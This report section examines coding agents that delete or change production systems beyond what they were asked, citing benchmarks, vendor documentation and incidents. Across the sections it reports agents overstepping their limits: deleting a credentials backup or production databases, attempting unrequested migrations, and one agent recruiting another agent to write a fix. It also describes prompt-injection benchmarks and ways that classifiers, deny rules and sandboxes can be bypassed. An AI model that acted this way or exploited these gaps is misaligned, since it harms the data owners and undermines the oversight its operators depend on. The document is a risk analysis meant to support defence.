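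An agent can also do too much when the task is fairly clear. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 scenarios, none involving an attacker, and about 7,500 runs across four agents and six models. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the last is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the backup.

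Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini command-line agent exceeded the task in 5.4–27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask before continuing, exceeded the task in 0.2–4.5% of runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the agent program.

The researchers also ran matched pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code went beyond the task in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. Qu and colleagues interpret this as a flaw in tests that spell out the limits, because the agent can follow the text without working out the boundaries. For developers, the result is encouraging because one paragraph of instructions removed the problem in this test, but it doesn't show that instructions are a dependable limit. The reported statistics imply about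 76 pairs, and zero failures in 76 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

These are not rates for ordinary use either. The researchers kept a scenario only if a scripted careless agent fell into more of its traps than a scripted cautious one, which excludes the many ordinary tasks with nothing nearby to break. They also counted reading certain sensitive files as going beyond the task, even if the agent changed nothing.

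In *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up by Qu, Liu and colleagues that involved several of the same researchers, agents went beyond the task in 19.5% of 10,000 runs across four agents and five models. SNARE was designed to find failures efficiently. It learned which kinds of scenario most often triggered the behaviour in each agent and ran more of those, and it added small nudges to the prompts or files. Its average will therefore be higher than that of a neutral sample of the same scenarios.

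The agents also ranked differently in the two studies. OpenHands was the most cautious agent in the first, but in *SNARE* it had the highest rate of any agent-model pairing, 57.2%, when it ran GLM-5. The lowest was 4.8%, for Gemini's agent with GPT-5.3-Codex. These differences give buyers reason to be wary of ranking agents by a single benchmark. Both studies found that the program around the model matters a great deal. In *SNARE*, it accounted for 56% of the variation between pairings, the model alone for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest.

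This kind of research is still rare. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of work on the security of coding agents, includes only one paper in its category for measurements of unrequested actions on harmless tasks, the first of these two.

### Tests that include attackers

Some of the most alarming figures about agents mix accidents with attacks or measure attacks alone. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks of three kinds. In some, an attacker had hidden instructions in the project's files. In others, there was no attack, but the agent could choose a risky method, such as resetting an entire database when a small targeted change would do. In the rest, the request was reasonable, but notes or settings in the project showed that carrying it out would be unsafe.

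Even the best model committed a harmful violation in more than 54% of runs. That figure combines all three kinds of task and includes runs in which the model only recommended an unsafe action, so it is not an accident rate. The design is still valuable because it treats the same command as routine in development and dangerous in production, and tests whether the model looks for signs of which environment it is in.

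*AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) altered 76 ordinary work tasks to make 328 versions, each with hostile content planted in the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on, the agent's stored memory or a connected tool. It ran every version on 20 combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code and Codex. Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68.0%) were unsafe, a label that covers attempts as well as completed harm. The study did not run the original tasks, so it cannot show how often the agents would have acted unsafely without an attack.

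In 97.4% of the study's unsafe runs, the agent also completed its assigned task, and this finding probably applies to accidents too. A user who checks only whether the work is done could easily miss the harm, which is another reason to think that studies based on complaints, such as the one by Tang and colleagues, undercount cases.

### Surveys of outages

Surveys of managers produce the highest figures. In one survey, 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, according to Stokel-Walker's *AI code causes real world production outages* (2026), an October article on the software engineering site LeadDev. The survey came from Undo, which makes debugging software, and covered 300 senior leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August 2026.

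The 81% is the share of organisations that had at least one incident, not the share of changes, agents or releases that caused one. If a large company releases AI-written code 1,000 times in six months and each release has a 0.2% chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. The survey result is therefore compatible with AI-written code that nearly always works. The result also depends on how each manager interpreted "linked to", and the survey gives no matching figure for code that people wrote.

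Most of the survey's other findings concern released code that teams later had to fix. More than nine in ten leaders reported serious defects, poorly optimised code or errors that had slipped past testing into production. They estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before the team fully understood it. An agent that deleted a live database could also count as an incident linked to AI coding tools, but the results Stokel-Walker reports do not separate such cases from faults in released code.

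Other surveys have the same focus and similar sponsors. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026) is based on 500 US engineers and engineering leaders, and also reports that one in four organisations had a complete outage caused directly by AI-generated code. Digital IT News' *State of Code Abundance 2026 Released by CloudBees* (2026) gives a figure of 81% for production failures tied to such code, based on more than 200 technology leaders. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) comes closer to a comparison, with 78% reporting more incidents once AI-generated code ships, but this figure is based on managers' reports, not a count of incidents.

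Undo, Qodo, CloudBees and New Relic all sell products for debugging, reviewing, delivering or monitoring software, so each benefits if customers worry about AI-written code. Their surveys are still reasonable evidence that managers at many companies blame AI-written code for some of their production problems, but they are very weak evidence about agents acting directly on live systems.

### The missing base rate

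Companies would most like to know how many damaging incidents occur each year per agent with production access, and how that compares with human engineers who have the same access and do similar work. There is no published figure for either group.

Both the incidents involving coding agents and the agents with production access are hard to count. Many incidents never become public, and a company can count the agents it gave production credentials but not those that could find stray credentials. When agents and developers share credentials, it is also hard to tell whose deletions are whose.

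Comparable data on human engineers is also missing, as none were tested on these benchmarks' tasks. Some people asked to delete "the old one" would guess wrong too. Public data can therefore neither confirm nor refute Amazon's statement that it has seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools.

Even with good data, the answer would depend on whether incidents are counted per command or in total. If an engineer makes one damaging mistake in every 5,000 commands and an agent makes one in every 10,000, the agent is twice as safe per command. But if the agent also runs ten times as many commands, it causes five times as many incidents. An engineer choosing who should run a particular command would care about the rate per command, while an insurer or a risk manager would care about the total.

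Cloud providers and large employers are best placed to measure how often this happens. If every agent had its own credential, a provider could count the deletions made by agents and by people, and how many in each group the customer later asked to reverse.

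## What do the makers of coding agents say about production?

Anthropic and OpenAI both document what their coding agents may do without asking a person first. Anthropic explicitly warns about production. For example, its *Running auto mode in production* lists "the occasional deleted production resource" among the results of switching off permission checks. OpenAI writes less about production, but Codex has tighter default technical limits than Claude Code.

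### Default settings

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command, a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls purposefully conservative. In August 2026 the company began replacing that default with auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic, auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Sessions in organisations with settings for US health privacy law still start in Manual mode, which asks before most actions. Unattended runs also start in Manual mode and block any action that needs approval unless somebody has allowed it in advance.

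Codex starts from a sandbox instead. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that on a developer's computer, the operating system confines the commands Codex runs. Within those limits, Codex can edit the project and run commands without asking, but it has to ask before it uses the network or edits files outside the project.

| | Claude Code (October–November 2026) | Codex (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
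| Runs without a person's approval | Most file reads, edits in the project folder, and whatever the classifier accepts | File reads, edits in the project folder, and commands inside the sandbox |
| Sandbox on a developer's computer | Off by default | On by default |
| Network access for commands | Available, subject to the classifier | Off by default |
| Production | Default block on production deployments and migrations; advice to review high-stakes changes personally | No specific warning in the guidance on sandboxing, approvals and network access |

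Suppose a developer at the booking company asks the agent to clean up old appointments, and it writes a command that would delete rows from the live database. By default, Codex would need the developer's permission to reach the database over the network. Claude Code would send the command to the classifier, and if the classifier accepted it, nobody would see it before it ran.

The Codex default protects production only while network access is off, and many ordinary tasks need the network. If a company turns on access in the settings and adds no network policy, commands can reach any address. OpenAI urges caution about this, citing prompt injection rather than accidents. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI requires the sandbox, and its network policy requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain.

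Codex also always requires approval before it calls a connected tool labelled "destructive". The tool's developer has to supply that label, so this safeguard could miss a database connector without one.

### What auto mode blocks

Anthropic based auto mode's rules partly on events inside the company. Its internal incident log includes a case in which an agent attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database. Anthropic attributes this to overeager behaviour and writes that it documented the pattern in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on how it tested the model. Opus 4.6 is also the model that deleted PocketOS's database.

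The list of actions that the classifier blocks by default is long. Anthropic includes these:

- deploying to production or running migrations there
- mass deletion in cloud storage
- running "terraform destroy" or its equivalents, or applying a plan that destroys resources
- deleting a resource that holds data, if the agent did not create it in that session and the user did not name it
- changing shared infrastructure or granting cloud permissions
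- posting a comment that triggers an automated deployment
- merging a code change that no person has approved

These rules cover much of what went wrong in the incidents. The third covers the command that wiped DataTalks.Club's platform, and the fourth would apply to a storage volume like the one PocketOS lost. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which the classifier stopped an agent at Anthropic. The agent attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

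However, a user can lift most of the blocks. Anthropic divides the rules into "hard" ones, which apply whatever the user wants, and "soft" ones, which the user can override by describing the exact action. The only built-in hard rule concerns data exfiltration, the transfer of private data to an outside destination. The rules on production deployments and deletions are soft. This is reasonable, because companies need to deploy software and sometimes delete databases, but it means the protection depends on the user understanding what they are authorising.

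The DataTalks.Club case shows the limitation. Today's auto mode should have stopped Alexey Grigorev's agent from running "terraform destroy" until he explicitly authorised it. He might well have authorised it, since he did not know that the state file had changed, and the classifier might not have had that information either. When Claude Code queries the classifier directly, it sends the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the output of those commands. This prevents hostile text in a file from influencing the classifier, but it also hides facts that could show what a command will destroy.

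The classifier also has to identify production machines. By default, its rules on remote connections treat any machine with "prod" in its name as sensitive, which would miss the booking company's live server if it were called "clinics-1". The company can list its sensitive machines, but that list replaces the name rule, so a live server with "prod" in its name could be missed if the company leaves it off the list.

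The deployment pipeline may be a larger gap. By default, the classifier lets an agent push code to the repository's main branch. If the booking company's pipeline releases whatever reaches that branch, an agent could change production without anyone's approval. A branch protection rule on the code-hosting service could prevent this, but the company would have to set one up. According to Anthropic's engineering account, the first version of auto mode blocked direct pushes to the main branch, so the classifier's default has become looser.

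Auto mode also makes the agent less likely to stop and ask clarifying questions. That is a doubtful choice for work on live systems, because vague requests often led agents to the wrong target in the tests by Ji and colleagues. The classifier has to make up for the missing questions, and Anthropic designed it to treat a request such as "clean up old branches" as too vague to authorise a deletion.

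OpenAI offers an optional equivalent, in which a second agent handles approval requests. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this second agent is meant to stop the coding agent from probing for credentials or taking destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. It reviews only actions that already needed approval, so everything inside the sandbox still runs without review.

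In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, no prompt injection succeeded against its latest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against a GPT-5.6 model under Auto-review. The evaluation tested resistance to attackers, and the ranking could be different for accidental deletions.

### Why Anthropic moved away from approval prompts

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, it put the figure at 97% and argued that many people were approving by reflex. A high approval rate does not prove this, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would also accept nearly all of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, though people can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger. A more telling figure from the company is that a quarter of interactive sessions start with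 permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline supports the idea of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they see so many. The testers had no real systems to lose, and a developer looking at their own production database might be more careful, but low stakes don't easily explain the decline because the stakes were the same throughout.

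A second analysis used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained an action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for.

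Anthropic's own records are evidence that coding agents sometimes do serious, unrequested damage, but they don't show how often. The safety systems had already selected the sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were or how many they were chosen from. The rating measures severity, so an action could score 7 without touching a live system. The comparison between the modes is also uncertain, because auto mode was optional at the time and the people who chose it may have been doing different work.

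The classifier did somewhat worse on real accidents. In Anthropic's test on 52 overeager actions from its employees' sessions, the first version missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

This was partly a deliberate trade-off. A fast first check missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second check reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. The company wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviewed every action carefully.

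Anthropic's advice on production has stayed much the same. It warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, it writes, "we still recommend reviewing Claude's actions yourself."

That recommendation is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which testers missed about six in seven dangerous commands. It makes more sense if personal review is rare. A developer who sees one request a week, to change the live database, can give it more attention than someone answering their fiftieth prompt of the day. Claude Code lets a company require a prompt for particular commands and leave the rest to auto mode. But fewer prompts may not be enough, because the testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

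### Instruction files and enforced controls

Coding agents read standing instructions from files in the project, usually CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for Codex. The booking company could write "never change the production database" in such a file, but Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration".

Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says that a model may not follow a written rule in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains a prompt injection. The company concludes that "an instruction is the wrong tool" for anything that must never happen.

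Jason Lemkin's code freeze at SaaStr was an instruction of this kind. Such a rule would have more force in auto mode, because the classifier treats a statement like "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions until the user lifts the rule. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code does not store the rule separately, so the classifier can lose it if Claude Code removes the message when condensing the earlier part of a long session to save space.

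Claude Code also offers several controls that operate outside the agent's own model:

- **Hooks** are checks that the surrounding program runs at set moments, such as before each tool call. A hook that runs a fixed script can refuse a command whatever the model decides. Other hooks ask a model for a judgement, so they are less predictable.
- **Deny rules** block matching commands in every permission mode. If an administrator sets them centrally, individual developers cannot override them.
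- **The sandbox** limits which files and network addresses a shell command can reach while it runs.

The company should not assume that its administrators' settings for the classifier are as firm as deny rules, because Anthropic notes that a developer's personal exception can override a soft rule the organisation has added. Someone who writes a custom list of soft rules and forgets to include the defaults also removes all the built-in ones, including the block on production deployments.

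Deny rules have a different weakness because they match the text of a command, not its effect. Anthropic gives an example for permission rules of this type: a rule for "git push" does not match "git -C <folder> push", although both commands send code to the repository. Similarly, a rule against a particular delete command might not catch a script that contains it.

The sandbox doesn't have this problem because the operating system restricts the running program, no matter how the agent wrote the command. Once the company has turned the sandbox on, most database drivers cannot connect to anything outside it, even a host on the allowed list. But many cloud services also accept commands as web requests. If the cloud provider's address is on the allowed list, the agent can still send the provider a request to delete the database.

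Other gaps come from settings that favour convenience. Anthropic says that Claude Code's connectors to external tools run outside the sandbox, as they do in Codex. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside, and in auto mode the classifier decides whether to allow the retry. If the sandbox cannot start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. An administrator can turn off the retries and set Claude Code to start only if the sandbox is working.

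Limits can also be set outside the agent product. After the SaaStr incident, for example, Replit announced the separation of development and production databases. If that separation holds, an agent working on the development copy won't delete live data even if it ignores an instruction. This measure depends less on the model's behaviour than any other that agent makers have announced in response to a deletion.

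### Credentials an agent can read and use

Claude Code's sandbox restricts commands' write access much more than their read access. Anthropic states that, by default, sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. There is no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the booking company would have to list each file and variable itself. It would also have to know that the former contractor's script contained a token.

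Codex had a similar weakness on developers' machines. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, written for the university's own users, warned that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of its configuration, although OpenAI's documentation described this as configurable. When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, the company makes a customer's configured secrets available only during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts. This default protects secrets better than giving every command access to them for the whole session.

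Claude Code can also "mask" a credential. The agent's commands receive a placeholder, and a separate program substitutes the real value when a request goes to an approved address. This makes the credential much harder to steal but does little to prevent accidents, because the request still arrives with the credential's full authority. If a masked token can delete the production database, the agent can still use it to do so.

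Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *Zero risk isn't the job* that an agent's environment should never hold "a credential worth stealing", which is mainly a defence against attackers. He also advises companies worried about losing a production database to remove the delete action from the agent's tools, which would prevent accidents too.

Clinton acknowledges that his second recommendation is harder to apply to coding agents. An administrator can remove the delete action from a connector in Anthropic's office products, but he warns that Claude Code could still delete a production resource through an engineer's browser or cloud command-line tool. At Anthropic itself, an internal agent wrote more than half of the code submitted for review as of July 2026. It works in temporary virtual machines that are separate from the company's production keys,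 and a person reviews the code before it is merged.

### Attackers, accidents and responsibility

Clinton proposes four questions for assessing an agent: what untrusted content it reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause, and whether the company can see what it did. He writes that if the agent reads no untrusted content, "the agent-specific risk is near zero" and the company should move quickly.

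This is poor advice for a coding agent with production access, because it lets a company skip Clinton's other questions on the assumption that serious harm starts with an attacker. There was no sign of hostile content in the four deletion and outage cases, so a company could have cleared every one of those agents after the first question. It would have found the danger by asking the second and third. Clinton also discusses the accidental deletion of a database elsewhere in the same article.

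He also describes an incident at Anthropic that shows why a company should not rely on an agent's past behaviour. Anthropic had an agent that helped staff respond to system failures. It could read production logs, post in Slack (a workplace chat service) and draft documents. In November 2025 Anthropic gave it a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and changed nothing else. During one failure, before any person had arrived, the agent found the cause and asked a second agent over Slack to write a fix, which nobody had designed it to do.

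No harm followed, because the second agent could only propose code for a person to review. If the second agent had been able to deploy its own changes, the first would have had a route to production that was not in its list of permissions. Clinton concludes that companies should not rely on what they believe today's model can't do when they set an agent's access.

He says an employee who uses a personal agent with their own credentials is accountable for the outcome, as they would be for anything else done with those credentials. If an agent has its own account for a single job, the company can limit and monitor that account. Accountability becomes unclear when an agent uses a person's authority in systems that the person is not watching.

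A coding agent in auto mode can easily end up in that unclear position. It often runs under the developer's own account, and Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets the agent work unattended for hours. At the booking company, the developer would be accountable for a command that a classifier approved while they were away.

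## What do cloud and database providers say about agents on their platforms?

A coding agent deletes a hosted database by sending a request to a provider such as AWS or Railway, which checks the credential and carries out the deletion. The provider can therefore refuse the request, delay it, or keep a copy of the database so that the customer can restore it. These controls work whichever agent made the request, even if it used a token it wasn't meant to find. But the provider usually sees only a valid request, which doesn't show whether anyone asked the agent to delete anything.

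Providers differ on how much access agents should have to production. Supabase tells customers not to connect agents to production, while AWS and Microsoft sell agents designed for live systems.

### The AWS framework for coding agents

AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* sets out a control framework for companies whose developers use coding agents. Its author-time controls apply while the agent writes code in the developer's editor, and include a "steering" file of standing security instructions, a reviewed specification of what must and must not change, and automatic scans. Its build-time controls apply in the deployment pipeline, where scanners check for exposed passwords and unsafe infrastructure settings, and a person approves the riskier changes.

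Both sets of controls apply to code as it moves to production. An agent that directly deletes a live database commits no code and starts no pipeline, so most of the framework doesn't apply to it.

The main exception is a risk that AWS calls "uncontrolled external access", which it ranks fifth of seven by severity. It concerns agents that query databases or modify infrastructure through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent a set of operations, such as listing tables or running a query. AWS advises companies to give each server only the tools the agent needs, and its own credential with limited permissions instead of the developer's. This would limit accidents as well as attacks. AWS also recommends human approval for irreversible actions, but only to counter prompt injection, the risk it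 ranks first.

The framework's biggest gap is that it has no specific control for agents that run cloud commands from the command line under a developer's login, without going through an MCP server. Alexey Grigorev's agent deleted the DataTalks.Club platform this way. AWS uses Kiro as its running example but does not discuss the Cost Explorer interruption. The framework's entry on "scope creep" is about unrequested code edits, such as disabling an unreliable test. For the period after deployment, it lists monitoring and incident triage, which would detect a deletion but not prevent it.

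AWS recommends starting with steering files and specifications, which it rates "highest impact, lowest effort", though it acknowledges that steering does not guarantee secure results. Starting there makes sense for code, because a scanner can later catch the agent's mistakes, but not for a command sent straight to a live database. AWS's framework therefore covers AI-written code thoroughly but only partly covers agents that act directly on live systems.

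### What Railway changed after PocketOS

Railway responded to the PocketOS deletion mainly by making deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours. Abdelwahab writes that Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups. Had both changes been in place, Jer Crane could probably have undone the deletion himself that Friday afternoon.

The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. In the forum thread *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a Railway employee told a customer that a project deleted in May 2026 could not be recovered because the 48 hours had passed.

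It also doesn't cover deletions inside the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer docrocket-mad had lost live data to a command that removes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. The customer cited Railway's recovery of PocketOS's data and asked for similar help, but was told that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. The storage volume still existed, so there was no volume deletion to reverse. An agent with the database password could cause the same kind of loss.

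Railway has changed its tokens less. After the incident, Abdelwahab promised only "another look" at how customers choose a token's level of access. Railway's *Public API* describes an account token that can do anything its owner can. Narrower tokens work only in one workspace, or in one environment within a project. Railway lists no read-only token, and none that can manage web domains but not delete storage.

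DigitalOcean, another cloud provider, separates permissions by action, and a customer has to add *database:delete* to a token separately. If PocketOS had been able to create a token for domains alone, the agent could not have used it to delete the database, even if it had found the token.

In August 2026, a Railway customer, dimau, asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* because an agent might delete production data. According to the accepted answer, Railway has no such token, but the customer could instruct the agent to ask first, which is not an enforced limit.

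Railway also wants agents to use its MCP server instead of sending raw requests. Abdelwahab wrote that, because the server has a predefined set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". This claim is too strong, because the tools Railway lists include ones that delete backups, remove database indexes and restore a database to an earlier time, and one that passes a free-form request to a second AI agent. The server marks destructive tools, but the customer's agent software determines whether a person sees a confirmation prompt.

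By default, the server reuses the developer's Railway login. It does not accept project tokens, Railway's narrowest kind, because Railway wants a user's identity for billing and audit records. Customers who connect through a browser login instead can limit the agent to chosen projects. Railway advises using the server only with non-critical environments "where possible", but one of its sample prompts is an instruction to redeploy a service in production.

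### Read-only modes and advice to stay off production

Supabase, which hosts Postgres databases, gives the clearest advice of any provider here: "Don't connect to production". It designed its MCP server only for development and testing. If a customer must connect the server to real data, Supabase recommends read-only mode, which runs every query as a database user that cannot write. The database rejects a delete command however the agent words it. Read-only mode also disables the tools that change a database's structure or pause a project.

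Supabase recommends read-only mode as the default, but its server allows writes unless the customer adds a setting to the server's web address. Supabase's dashboard can generate an address that includes the recommended settings, but an agent connected through the plain address can write to every project in the organisation.

Supabase gives data exposure as its main reason for keeping agents off production. Its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* describes deletion of data by a model as the common fear and prompt injection as the real threat. That ranking makes sense in read-only mode, where an agent cannot delete data but an attacker could still steal it. The ranking is less useful to a company that leaves write access on, because an agent can delete the wrong table without any prompt injection.

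HashiCorp makes Terraform, the infrastructure-as-code tool in the DataTalks.Club case, and its MCP server has a safer default. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server reference* says an agent cannot apply changes or destroy infrastructure through the server until the customer turns on a setting that allows these operations. With the setting on, the agent can request a plan that removes infrastructure and have the server approve it automatically. HashiCorp also describes updating a workspace (a managed set of infrastructure) as potentially destructive, but does not require the setting for it.

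This default would not have saved Grigorev's platform, because his agent used the command line. A provider's restrictions on its MCP server apply only to requests made through that server, so the credential itself needs limits too.

HashiCorp recognises that harm can occur without an attacker. Its *Security model for Terraform MCP server* lists hallucination, in which a model generates false information, alongside four kinds of attack. But HashiCorp only advises users to "always validate" before making changes, and doesn't recommend keeping agents away from production. Its *Security model for Vault MCP server*, which covers its product for storing secrets, is more specific. There, HashiCorp tells customers not to use a root or shared token, and to switch off privileged operations if they don't want the agent to create, edit or remove secrets.

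HashiCorp is less consistent about whether agents need new access rules. Its *Terraform MCP server is now generally available* presents enforcing a customer's existing permissions as a security feature. But in its announcement of agent support for Vault, the company writes that agents need "a fundamentally different authorization model". *Rethinking infrastructure access in the age of agentic AI*, also from HashiCorp, adds that MCP servers are not designed for this kind of access control, and promotes another HashiCorp product, Boundary. HashiCorp benefits from selling these products, but the point is sound, because existing permissions only stop an agent from doing more than its user can, and a developer's permissions may already include deleting production.

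Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* contains the most complete set of controls for this problem. Google warns that agents can make "non-reversible changes to resources" and advises giving each agent its own identity with only the permissions it needs. It also recommends a deny policy, a rule in the customer's cloud account, to block tools with write access from production resources. Google presents this policy mainly as a defence against malicious tools and tools added without the customer's approval, but it would also stop an agent from using a write tool on production by mistake.

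Google also tells customers to plan for recovery in advance, because they are responsible for enabling the recovery features of the services they use. The booking company would have to check that these features are on before connecting an agent.

### Agents sold to investigate and repair live systems

Some providers sell agents built specifically to work on production systems. When a service fails, AWS DevOps Agent or Azure SRE Agent reads logs, looks for the cause and proposes a repair. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) These agents use similar models to coding agents and can act on the same systems, though they are not mainly for writing code.

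In mid-June 2026, AWS still documented that its agent's tools could not change a customer's resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases. It told customers to make sure any tools they added were read-only too. On 23 June, AWS created *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a set of permissions for "operator-approved mutations", meaning changes that a person has agreed to.

Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, a customer's test that quotes AWS's user guide, explains the approval process. The customer registers a role with elevated permissions, but an operator must approve each action before the agent can use it. AWS then issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation. Even if the role is very broad, approval to change one firewall rule does not let the agent delete a database. PocketOS, by contrast, had a permanent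 token that was created for one job but could do nearly everything.

| | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | Reads the accounts the customer connects | Reads the resources the customer connects |
| How it gets permission to make changes | The customer registers an elevated role | The customer assigns write permissions, or an administrator authorises one operation |
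| Approval for changes | Every action | Every action in Review mode, none in Autonomous mode |

Microsoft allows its agent more independence but sets firm limits. Its *Execute mitigations* states that the agent cannot change a resource the customer has locked as read-only, whatever permissions it has, and that delete operations are "blocked entirely". Microsoft recommends starting with access to a single resource. It suggests limiting production access to one resource group and reserves access to a whole subscription for development and testing.

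Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review mode for production incidents and Autonomous mode for staging incidents. It advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it handle any type of task alone. According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, only administrators can approve actions in Review mode.

These limits are much tighter than those on a coding agent running under a developer's login, even though the products are meant for production. The vendors designed these agents' access with live systems in mind, whereas a coding agent often inherits its access by accident. A company could therefore restrict its repair agent while a coding agent on a developer's laptop has far more power over the same database.

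Providers are starting to let customers treat agent and developer access differently. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent* notes that AWS customers can write permission rules that distinguish requests made through AWS's MCP server from direct requests. But a coding agent's command-line requests would still look like the developer's.

### Should agents be the first responders?

At many software companies, engineers take turns being on call to respond to failures at any hour. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, software engineer Boris Tane (2026) argues that agents should take over as first responders. He is building a company on this idea.

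Tane argues that companies set their alarms to ignore small anomalies because they can't wake an engineer for every one, so they miss early signs of trouble. An agent could examine thousands of weak signals, dismiss the false alarms and investigate the rest. Tane also thinks agents have made the old system unworkable, because they write code faster than people can work out what broke. He proposes that the agent fix what it can and call a person only for something new.

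Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He expects agents to resolve many incidents, but worries about the rare one that is too complicated for them. He compares an on-call agent to an automatic control system, which has to be complex to handle many situations. That complexity makes it harder for people to understand what the system is doing when it fails. He cites the crash of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as examples of complex control systems behaving unexpectedly.

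Tane expects an agent to ask for help when it reaches its limits. Hochstein fears that it will instead try a repair, make things worse and try again. Engineers would then join late and have to deal with both the original fault and the agent's changes. They might also have to counteract an agent that was still making changes.

Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about when to grant an agent write access. Tane suggests starting with read access to monitoring data for one noisy alarm, and comparing the agent's conclusions with an engineer's for two weeks. He also writes that an investigation should end in a proposed code change, which a person accepts or rejects, so a bad repair would be reviewed before it took effect. Hochstein's scenario requires an agent that can change the live system without asking. Tane also allows for this when he lists "automation" as another way to deliver a fix.

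Anthropic's practice falls between the two positions. *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's build and test systems fail. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and it most often contributes to a repair by writing a code change, which the engineer on call reviews and releases. But the same engineer also runs a separate agent, with his own permissions, that automatically increases or reduces the use of new features during their release. Anthropic sells the product, and an internal build system is less risky than a customer database. Still, its division of work is sensible, because reducing a feature's use is much easier to reverse than deleting data.

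Palcuie (2026), another Anthropic engineer, partly supports Hochstein's concern in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, saying that language models are excellent at reading logs but still struggle to distinguish a cause from a coincidence. An agent with that weakness could confidently repair the wrong thing. However, Hochstein's scenario is a prediction, as he gives no example of an on-call agent making an outage worse.

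Azure SRE Agent would allow something like it if a customer combined write permissions with Autonomous mode. Microsoft's block on deletions would prevent some of the worst outcomes, but a series of bad configuration changes could still prolong an outage. AWS's rule would require a person to approve every repair, but that person might be an engineer who has just woken up and has to decide, under pressure to restore the service, whether to trust the agent's explanation.

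## Do security frameworks name this risk?

Most security teams start from published lists of risks and attacks when they assess a new kind of software, so they can easily overlook a risk that those lists omit. The best-known lists for AI come from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2025) says its generative AI project covers "security and safety risks", which puts accidents in scope.

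OWASP has no separate entry for a coding agent that damages a live system. It covers accidents caused by agents under several headings, and in one guide it tells developers to keep coding agents away from production credentials. MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes data destruction through an agent's tools, but only as something an attacker does.

### Excessive Agency

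OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), published in August, ranks Excessive Agency third among the risks of software built on large language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP defines it as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a model. This definition can cover ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. The previous edition's entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, applies regardless of what causes the model to malfunction.

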